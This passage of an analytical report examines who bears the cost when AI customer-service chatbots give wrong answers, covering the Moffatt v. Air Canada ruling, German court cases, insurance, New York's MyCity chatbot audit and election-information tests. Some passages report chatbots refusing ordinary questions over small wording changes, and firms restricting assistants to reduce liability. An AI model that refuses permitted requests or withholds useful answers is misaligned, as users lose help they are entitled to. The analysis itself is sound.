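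Staff and unions fighting job cuts have good reason to call the software useless, but the bank's admission confirmed what employees had reported about their workload. Employees probably know less about the quality of the software's advice, because customers who accept a wrong answer never reach them. They may therefore overestimate how often an assistant fails to answer and underestimate how often it misleads customers.

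Their evidence also becomes scarcer as automation proceeds, because a firm that replaces most of its human agents loses the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. Those who remain may be afraid to say so, and staff who do speak up still need someone, such as a union, to take up their case. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* notes that only 13.1% of Australian workers belonged to a union in August 2024, and 9.9% of American workers.

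Some harm to customers does not show up in the service team's workload. In December 2025 Commonwealth Bank paid a $93 million refund after charging low-income customers excessive fees, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). In July 2026 the consumer regulator ordered it to move about 1.5 million customers to accounts with low fees or none. These problems were with the bank's charges, and no one has reported a fault in its software. Customers who do not know that a cheaper account exists have no reason to call about it, so even an observant service team might have heard little from them.

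### The bank since the reversal

The bank kept the 45 jobs but did not slow its automation. By July 2026 a new service platform, built with Microsoft, was handling more than two million phone and message conversations a month. The software identifies what the customer wants and routes the conversation accordingly. A chatbot answers simple questions, sometimes after looking up current public information. A regulated matter such as a fraud dispute follows a fixed procedure. If the customer's language suggests they are vulnerable, the conversation goes to a human agent, along with a summary and suggested replies.

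Routing by subject is a sensible safeguard because customers do not have to realise that they need help. The bank can send every fraud dispute through the same procedure, whether or not the customer sounds worried. Routing by subject works less well when a question seems routine but has an unusual answer, because the software has to detect the difficulty before it can route the question correctly.

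Commonwealth Bank says that 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. This measure is close to a containment rate and has the same weakness unless the bank checks that the customer's problem was solved. According to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* (2026), the bank plans to extend the system to its other divisions, and the design allows it to add voice bots.

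The bank measures its agent-assist tools by speed too. In *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), it reported that its Compass AI tool had answered more than 500,000 questions from business bankers since July 2024, over three times faster than searching by hand. The report also mentions a toolkit that developers use to evaluate the quality of the bank's generative AI, so the bank may well know more about accuracy than these figures show.

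A newer product, CommBank Companion, comes closer to giving advice. The bank said in *Reimagining banking with CommBank Companion* (2026) that it does not provide financial advice or help with credit on regulated products. But Michael West Media's *Aussie bank quietly testing customer AI ‘companion’* describes an example in which a 28-year-old called Alex asks what a house is worth and how to save for the deposit. Alex may rely on the answer for the largest purchase of her life, whether or not it legally counts as advice. She would probably never find out if the plan made her save for two years longer than necessary.

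The bank has also cut many other jobs. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union counted more than 1,000 cuts in 2026, many of them in technology. The bank said over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles within the bank. These figures make it hard to present the 2025 reversal as a general retreat from cutting jobs, though they do not show that the bank is again replacing service staff with assistants.

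A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks to hearings in November 2026, with job cuts a main topic. Its chair, Ed Husic, questioned whether directors' insurance would cover boards that introduce AI without thinking through the consequences. This is only a warning so far, but if the insurance did not cover them, directors could have to pay for some failures themselves, which would give them a reason to ask about error rates as well as savings.

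### How many firms have reversed?

Two famous cases are little evidence of how common reversals are, and the surveys that journalists cite don't establish this either. ITPro mentions research from 2025 in which half of companies intended to abandon plans to replace service staff with AI by 2027. It also reports that about a third of British technology leaders had cut staff in favour of AI, and 55% of those thought they had acted too hastily.

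ITPro does not say who produced these numbers. The first closely matches a 2025 forecast by Gartner, which sells research and advice to managers. Gartner predicted that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would drop those plans by 2027. The 55% matches a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. Both companies sell to managers who are unsure how many people they need, so neither has much reason to play down the difficulties of cutting staff.

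Neither number measures how many firms cut service staff and then brought them back, since dropping a plan to cut staff doesn't reverse a cut, and a firm can regret a cut without rehiring anyone. The survey of regrets also covered more than customer service. If a third of firms made cuts and 55% of those had regrets, then about 18% of all the firms surveyed regretted a cut, which is much less striking than "more than half".

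Even an accurate count of reversals would be a poor guide to the quality of advice. Firms reverse staff cuts, as Klarna and Commonwealth Bank did, when costs rise, customers complain or employees object. An assistant that gives plausible but wrong answers may cause none of these problems, and the firm using it would then appear in the survey as a success.

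## Air Canada and who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer

Commonwealth Bank's employees had a union and a workplace tribunal to take up their case, but a customer who loses money through a chatbot's wrong answer usually has to claim alone. Few are known to have done so. The best-known is Jake Moffatt, who won C$812.02 from Air Canada in February 2024 at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia. Lawyers as far away as South Africa cite the case as a guide to how courts may treat chatbots.

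### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

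Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the two discussed late claims. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, a day before the flight home, so part of the claim may have met the airline's rule, although the tribunal did not discuss this.

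In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a C$200 coupon.

Air Canada's chatbot may have returned a scripted answer that was out of date. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many accounts still treat this as a case of AI making something up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for example, calls the policy fabricated. If the answer was scripted, every passenger who asked the same question would have got the same wrong answer, yet only Moffatt's claim became widely known.

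### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. This type of claim has five elements and covers careless false statements that cause a loss to someone who reasonably relies on them.

| The customer must prove that | Rivers's finding | Where another customer might fail |
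|---|---|---|
| The firm owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer | Seldom a problem for a paying customer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page | The customer kept no copy of the conversation |
| The firm was careless | The airline did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | The firm can show that it tested the assistant properly |
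| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was right | The firm had already sent the right answer |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price | The customer would have done the same anyway |

The finding of carelessness has the least support, because Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had tested or maintained its chatbot. A better-prepared firm might produce such evidence. If it persuaded a court that it had taken reasonable care and that 8% of answers would still be wrong, it would owe nothing for those errors. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be moving towards strict liability, under which even a careful firm pays.

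Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from anyone acting on its behalf, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which he found remarkable. The phrase is his, although news reports often attribute the idea to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

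If he had decided otherwise, firms would have had a strong reason to automate that was unrelated to cost or quality. In the earlier worked example, a human agent costs $6 a contact and causes $5 of expected harm. A firm that paid for its human agents' errors but not its assistant's would pay $11 a contact for the agent and $0.50 for the assistant, so it would choose the assistant however often it was wrong.

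The airline also pointed out that the right information was on the page the chatbot linked to. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A lawyer at the law firm Pinsent Masons concludes that the tribunal thought the airline better placed than its customer to ensure the information was accurate. Holding the airline responsible also makes economic sense, because it can correct its chatbot once, whereas passengers who don't know which answers are wrong would have to check all of them.

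The British ombudsman did expect Mrs H to check the date for her mortgage charge, but her bank had also given her the correct date. Moffatt had only the chatbot's reply and a link. Bank customers may often be in Mrs H's position, because the right answer is usually somewhere in the papers they signed.

### What the award cost the airline

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference he calculated between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. He also awarded C$36.14 in interest and the C$125 tribunal fee. Rivers seems to have made two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto with taxes comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been C$670.88.

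Four conditions must hold before a bad answer costs a firm anything, and Moffatt's case met all of them. The chatbot had promised money, so the mistake came to light when the airline refused to pay. The screenshot showed whose mistake it was. The tribunal was cheap, did not require a lawyer and decided the case on paper. The loss was large enough for someone as persistent as Moffatt to pursue for 15 months.

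The airline also defended itself poorly. It relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been.

To see whether such awards deter firms, suppose a firm faces the same choice as in the worked example, with all sums in Canadian dollars. The assistant saves $5.50 a contact and adds ten wrong answers per hundred contacts. If each extra wrong answer costs the customer $650.88, the harm is about $65 a contact. But the firm loses by switching only if more than about 7% of the customers who get these extra wrong answers win an award like Moffatt's. If one in a thousand of them does, the awards cost the firm 8 cents a contact.

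Bad publicity may have hurt Air Canada more than the award did. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* raises the question of whether the airline should have settled. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman pointed out that it may have tried. But publicity is an unreliable penalty. Such cases will probably stop making the news once they are common, and a firm can avoid the risk by settling quietly.

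Air Canada's most useful response came a year before the award, when it noted the chatbot's error in order to fix it. Even when few customers complain, their complaints therefore have some value to a firm that investigates them.

### A German clinic's chatbot

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, ruled on the chatbot of another company, Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment business run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor has that qualification. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment.

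According to Aesthetify, the contractor that built the chatbot trained it only on the company's web pages and common questions, none of which contained the false claim. If this is right, accurate source material is not enough to prevent such errors.

The company argued that the software worked autonomously and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The court replied that the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could set limits on it. The company had shown this by switching the chatbot off as soon as it received a warning letter and then changing it to stop the false answers. The court added that a careful company would have foreseen such an obvious question and made the same changes before launch.

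The court also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. It did not decide whether a company is liable for a false statement that a user provokes with leading questions.

Unlike Moffatt, the association did not need to show that anybody had relied on the answers or lost money. This removes much of the difficulty with credence goods, because an organisation that knows the right answer can act for customers who don't. But the order mainly concerns future conduct, and no patient received compensation. Aesthetify had to pay €260 for the warning letter as well as the costs of the case, and it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify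 GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not yet final in June, since the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Google's AI Overviews

Later that month, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, though it became news in June. Two related publishing companies had complained about the overviews for searches that combined one of their names with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overviews answered yes and described subscription traps and dubious invoices, apparently because the AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

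German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court did not extend this protection to the overviews, because they reworded the results and contained claims found in none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue for those claims.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this did not release Google from liability. It compared the overviews to magazine headlines, for which publishers are liable even if the article inside corrects the impression the headline gives. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. After the ruling, Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The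 Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The order is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the statements but awards no damages. By 15 June Google was preparing to appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

This kind of error is much easier to act against than wrong advice. The publishers knew the truth about themselves and could run the search again to collect evidence. They did not have to show that Google was at fault or that any reader had believed the overview. A bank's customer gets an answer in private, doesn't know what the right answer is, and has to prove both reliance and loss. The customer may also have agreed to terms by using the assistant, which the publishers had not.

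Another German court reached a different conclusion four days later. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company brought trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search content about imitation scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected the claims partly because users understand that such summaries come from other people's websites. That reasoning would do little to protect a bank whose assistant explains the bank's own fees, since customers have good reason to think the assistant speaks for the bank.

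Two earlier German rulings are closer to Munich's. In September 2025 a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false claim that an association received government money (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). That month a Frankfurt court accepted that competition law could in principle make Google liable for an overview. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That is too broad for search engines, given the Berlin ruling, but it fairly summarizes how courts have treated chatbots on companies' own websites.

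There are still very few of those decisions. DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling in June 2026, and *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) reported none in South Africa in October. A California law passed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and New York has proposed a similar rule. A Californian firm can still argue that the customer was partly at fault, perhaps for not checking the chatbot's answer.

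US customers might also rely on apparent authority, a doctrine that *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies to customer-service chatbots. It requires a firm to keep a promise made on its behalf if the firm's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the promise was authorized. The customer would not have to prove that the firm was careless. But the doctrine only helps customers who were promised something, not those the chatbot wrongly turned away.

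### Disclaimers and terms of use

A firm can try to avoid paying by warning customers that its assistant may be wrong or by excluding liability in its terms of use. *Moffatt* does not settle whether this works, because the airline never produced its terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), an email exchange among legal academics, one participant asked whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

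The German courts did not accept that general awareness of AI's mistakes could replace a warning. The Munich court noted that the overviews gave no sign of being unreliable, so it is unclear whether a prominent warning would have changed the result.

A warning did help the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had good reason to doubt the answer. A warning would not necessarily protect a bank, because the journalist was using a general chatbot to summarise a lawsuit and could check the answer against the lawsuit itself, while a bank's customer is asking the bank about its own rules.

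The wording of the warning probably matters. If a firm warns only that any answer may be wrong, customers don't know which answers to check. Those who take the warning seriously have to check everything, so some of the firm's savings come from work that customers do unpaid. The firm could instead warn that the assistant cannot confirm repayment charges and give the number of someone who can. Customers would then know when not to rely on the assistant, and the firm would have a better argument that relying on it was unreasonable.

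### Insurance as a price on errors

A firm that may have to pay for wrong answers can buy insurance, and the premium puts a price on its errors. Suppose, as before, that each error does $100 of harm and that customers detect one error in ten and are fully compensated for it. An assistant that is wrong 15% of the time will generate $1.50 of claims per contact. If better software cut the error rate to 8%, claims would fall to $0.80. An insurer that tracked accuracy could then lower the premium by $0.70 per contact, although the improvement would prevent $7 of harm to customers.

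Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks than price them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies cover injuries, damaged property and certain other harms, including defamation. The exclusions therefore matter more for a case like the one in Munich than for a wrong answer about a fee, which usually falls under professional liability insurance.

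An exclusion gives the firm more reason to be careful, because it has to pay the claims itself. This matters mainly when the same wrong answer goes to many people, since a large company would pay a single award of C$812 out of its own funds anyway. If 10,000 passengers had each lost as much as Moffatt and claimed, the airline would have owed C$6.5 million in damages. Human agents tend to make different mistakes, so their employer's claims are spread out, but an assistant can repeat one mistake in every conversation. Insurers find losses that arrive together much harder to cover.

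In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses from underperforming AI tools such as chatbots. Armilla evaluates a system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than assessed. According to the Financial Times, Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

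This kind of policy pays only if the chatbot's performance deteriorates. If the chatbot continued to get 5% of its answers wrong, as expected, the firm or its customers would bear the cost. Still, the insurer has a reason to measure whether answers are correct, because its own money is at stake.

### Does legal liability make firms careful?

The argument for legal liability is that a firm that pays for all the harm it causes will use an assistant only where the savings exceed the extra harm. It will also correct errors whenever that costs less than the resulting claims. Liability was the most reliable protection in the laboratory markets. The Hamm case also gives some practical support, since a warning letter was enough to make Aesthetify fix its chatbot at once.

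One reply is that firms are not held liable for errors that nobody detects. Courts could compensate by awarding a multiple of the loss, but Rivers awarded no more than the loss. A multiple would also not correct for the fact that mistaken promises are more likely to be discovered than mistaken refusals. A firm that pays for its assistant's mistaken promises but not for its mistaken refusals can reduce its payouts by making the assistant less generous. The firm's legal record would then improve, even though some customers would lose refunds they were entitled to.

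Many people who detect an error will not claim either. Someone who has lost $100 and expects to spend ten hours on the case would earn $10 an hour if they won and lose the tribunal fee if they didn't. Lawsuits by consumer associations are the best remedy, because one case can deal with an error that cost thousands of people a small amount each. The threat of a €250,000 fine is also much harder to ignore than an award of a few hundred dollars. But an injunction against particular statements, like the one in Hamm, does not prevent unrelated mistakes.

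Critics also worry that strict rules will make firms withdraw useful free advice. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. This concern is economically sound. Suppose a free assistant costs the firm $0.50 per contact to run, a right answer is worth $10 to the customer, and a wrong one does $100 of harm. If 8% of answers are wrong, customers gain an average of $9.20 per contact from right answers and lose $8 from wrong ones. After the running cost, the net benefit is $0.70. A firm that had to pay for the harm but could not charge for the benefit would lose $8.50 per contact and shut the service down.

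The size of the danger depends on what the firm would do instead. A bank cannot easily stop answering questions about its own charges, and human agents would cost it more, so it has good reason to keep an assistant and make it more accurate. A search engine, by contrast, can drop its summaries and still show links. Google argued in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had offered no support for this claim.

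Companies are more likely to limit what their chatbots answer than to shut them down, and Aesthetify's fix may be an example. The company instructed its chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removes the word from its replies. The chatbot will no longer falsely tell patients that a doctor is a specialist, but it may now also be unable to say plainly that a doctor is not one, which is the answer that would best serve someone choosing a surgeon.

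## New York's MyCity chatbot and testing by outsiders

Few customers pursue a claim as far as Moffatt did, so most of an assistant's mistakes never reach a court. Journalists and nonprofits can find some of them sooner by asking questions they already know the answers to. In 2024, reporters tested New York City's MyCity chatbot this way and found that it told businesses to break the law, but the city kept it online for almost two more years.

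### What the chatbot told business owners

The city announced the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an online portal for its services. According to the NYC Mayor's Office *Transcript* of the event, the chatbot would draw on more than 2,000 city web pages to help small business owners follow the rules, apply for permits and find incentives without having to search the pages themselves. It ran on Microsoft's cloud AI service.

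Five months later, two nonprofit newsrooms tested the chatbot with questions that a business owner or landlord might ask. They published their investigation on 29 March 2024, and The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026) reprints it. Three of the wrong answers show the trouble an owner could have got into.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no city rule prevents it | No, a city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept cash |
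| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though an employer can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Must a landlord accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |

The business magazine Entrepreneur also found that the chatbot wrongly said shops did not have to display a price that included any credit-card surcharge. A law that had taken effect that February required it. Out-of-date information might explain this mistake, but it hardly explains the error about the cash law, which was four years old.

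A café owner who believed the first answer in the table would have had no reason to doubt it until a cash customer complained or an inspector visited, perhaps months later. In the meantime, customers with cards would have paid as usual, and those with only cash would have left. An employer who took workers' tips would even have been better off until a worker made a claim.

Most of the harm in these examples falls on people who never used the chatbot, such as the waiter who loses the tips or the family the landlord turns away. They are even less likely than the user to learn that a chatbot was involved. The Markup said it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false answers.

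### Disclaimers instead of closure

The page already carried a small note about errors when the investigation appeared. Within days the city added a more prominent warning telling users to double-check every answer and not to treat it as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

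Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas" but said the city would fix them. His chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes at first and improved with use. The comparison is weak because a shopkeeper may break a law for years without noticing, while drivers soon notice that they are on the wrong street.

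The city improved some answers and also seems to have restricted which questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business matters to city services in general. That December the New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), which is the best account of how well the chatbot was working by then.

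The technology office told the auditors that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the wrong total. They divided by the number of questions asked and put the rate for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also doubted the underlying records, which showed no inconsistent answers that month. When the auditors twice asked the chatbot a question about a restaurant's rubbish, it first said it had no information and then answered in detail.

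The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. Users asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people left a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the office reported about 2.25% because it counted everyone who left no rating as having no complaint. Neither figure measures the error rate, since people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to rate it badly.

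Most of the failures the auditors described were refusals, often caused by small changes in wording. The chatbot gave a detailed answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but no useful answer about camps for a "kid 5 year old". Users notice a refusal, so the chatbot may have become less dangerous as it became less useful. However, the auditors did not report how it now answered the questions from 2024.

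They recommended structured tests designed to find its flaws. The office rejected the advice, saying it already did such testing, but supplied only a one-page summary from 2023 as evidence. It had no plans to move the chatbot out of its trial phase.

### The closure

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a shortfall of $12 billion over two fiscal years. *Mayor Mamdani Details “Adams Budget Crisis”* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) blames the shortfall on his predecessor. When reporters asked what he might cut, he named the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable" and said was costing around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website.

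The reporters' work contributed to this. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). But it took 22 months, a change of government and a budget crisis for anyone to act on the investigation. Half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the shortfall, and Mamdani acknowledged it would not close the gap.

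The saving may have been smaller still. The city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 building the chatbot's foundations, and closing it could not recover that money. Its running cost is unclear. If people had used it throughout its life as much as they did in the summer of 2025, it would have answered about 31,000 questions, at a building cost of roughly $19 each. That is three times the cost of a human agent in the earlier worked example, so the chatbot may have been poor value even without its mistakes. Heavier use in its first months would lower the cost per question.

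### Why detection changed so little

Four conditions must hold before a provider faces any consequences for a wrong answer, and the first is that someone detects it. The reporters fully met that condition, but the other three were largely missing.

A shopkeeper could not switch to another city's chatbot to learn New York's rules. The alternatives were to pay a lawyer or read the web pages the MyCity chatbot was supposed to replace. The chatbot was free, so the city would have lost no revenue if everyone had stopped using it.

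A legal claim would also have been difficult. The city said it would delete conversations within 30 days, and a fine might come much later, so a shopkeeper without a screenshot would have had little proof of what the chatbot had said. By 2026 visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. A court might also hesitate to make the city refund a fine to someone who had broken the law. A claim might still have succeeded, but few small businesses would have thought it worth the trouble.

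At a public discussion in March 2024, the city's commissioner for small business, Kevin Kim, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government could not risk losing people's trust. Yet Air Canada had to pay its customer, while the city could leave its chatbot running. The city has since proposed rules for companies' automated customer service.

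### Testing chatbots on voting rules

Companies that sell general chatbots have more to lose from a poor test result, because their users can easily switch to a rival. Several groups tested such chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Voting rules suit this kind of test because questions about them have official answers. Someone wrongly told that they cannot vote may never discover the mistake, just like someone wrongly refused a refund.

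The largest of these tests covered seven products and had collected more than 150,000 answers by late October. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as their questions, to match what people really ask. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

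Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If the sample included the same number of answers from each product, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. A voter could therefore avoid much of the risk by choosing a more accurate chatbot, but only if someone published the results for each product.

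A smaller test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found a similar error rate. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June, asking them 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. They had written complete answers beforehand, using official sources. In English, 12% of the models' answers were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% left out something a voter might need.

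OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 84% of the time. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 English answers per model, chance could easily account for the differences among those four, but not for their gap from the top two. All six did worse in Spanish, with the overall score falling from 71% in English to 55%, mostly because the answers left out more.

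When the questions contained false or misleading claims about elections, the models rejected the claims 91% of the time in English and endorsed them in only 1% of cases. Accuracy seems to have improved since 2024, when the election officials and AI experts in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of five models' answers inaccurate. The questions and graders were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

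De la Fuente and colleagues also found that a lack of sources is a warning sign voters can see for themselves. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were accurate and complete. Beyond that, the number of citations was not much help, since GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources and Gemini the most.

### What makes an outside test convincing

Testers need to decide what the correct answers are before they run a test. The New York technology office graded its own chatbot, and its dispute with the auditors was partly about what counted as a correct answer. Even with an answer key, the result depends heavily on how strictly the testers grade. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a third test, by Forum AI, in which the choice of grading standard greatly changed the result.

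| Test | Narrower standard | Wider standard |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, voting rules | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% inaccurate or outdated |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, voting rules in English | 12% inaccurate or outdated | 29% inaccurate, outdated or incomplete |
| Forum AI, elections in general | 36% contained a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |

The narrower standards are more useful for estimating harm because the wider ones include faults that may not matter to a particular user. However, leaving out a deadline can do as much damage as getting it wrong.

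Testers also need to repeat their questions, because the same chatbot can give different answers. New York's once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. Ten of the reporter's colleagues then asked the same question, and all got the wrong answer. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 30% of the time, a single attempt will miss the problem 70% of the time, while ten attempts will miss it about 3% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once. This hardly matters for an average over 150 questions, but it makes their result for any single question unreliable.

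Publishing the results under each product's name lets customers compare accuracy before they rely on an answer, which they otherwise can't do. Publishing the questions lets others repeat the test, and New York's auditors included answers that journalists had already exposed in their own tests. But a company can then correct its answers to the published questions without fixing its answers to similar ones. Testers can guard against this by keeping some questions secret.

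### Where outsiders cannot see

Outsiders often test a version of the software that the public does not use. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards built into the public products. A company with a poor score can therefore reply that its customers would have got better answers. Testing the public product avoids this objection but takes more work. For the sixth model, Meta's, the researchers had to type every question by hand and could not be sure that the chatbot's memory was clear each time.

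Direct questions can also make a chatbot look better than it is. In Utah, voters are supposed to write four digits from an identity document on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by post, as a voter who had never heard of the rule would, and only 4 of 36 answers mentioned it.

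Many answers depend on facts about the person asking, so for *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, but this did not prevent significant errors.

An outside tester can easily supply an address, but not a bank account. Anyone can check what a bank's assistant says about its published fees, just as they can test a tax assistant on published tax rules. But to check what it tells Mrs H about her own mortgage, a tester would need a mortgage like hers. Outside tests therefore work best for general rules. The bank has both the conversation and the correct answer when a customer asks about their own account, while an outsider usually has neither.

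## Paid advice: tax assistants, a "robot lawyer" and a consulting report

Business owners paid nothing for New York's chatbot, so the city had no fee to return when its answers were wrong. The makers of American tax software promise to refund customers, or to pay their penalties, if the software makes certain mistakes. Buyers of other kinds of advice may have to rely on advertising law or on the contract they signed. Each of these can make a seller pay for bad advice without a customer going to court, but only if somebody notices a fault that it covers.

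### Why taxpayers rarely discover bad advice

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a self-employed designer that she cannot deduct $2,000 she spent on equipment. If her top income tax rate is 22%, she overpays by $440. She may still get a refund, on time and in the amount shown on her screen. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't know about the equipment, so it has no reason to contact her.

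Such a mistake usually stays hidden until someone else looks at the return. *Paid Tax Preparers*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes a man whose friend had prepared three years of his tax returns. When he took them to a professional, he learned that he had missed out on tax credits and overpaid by more than $6,200. He would probably never have found out if he had kept going back to his friend.

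Mistakes in the customer's favour are more likely to be discovered. The IRS compares returns with the forms that employers and banks send it, so it can spot missing wages or interest. But it has no such record of a waiter's cash tips or a designer's equipment, and it audits well under 1% of individual returns. An audit may come years after the advice, when the customer has forgotten who gave it.

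Customers therefore know how large their refund is but not how large it should be, so a tax preparer can please them, and win their friends as customers, by claiming too much. The preparer gains nothing when a client overpays, unlike a bank, which keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a refund.

### The 2024 tests of two tax assistants

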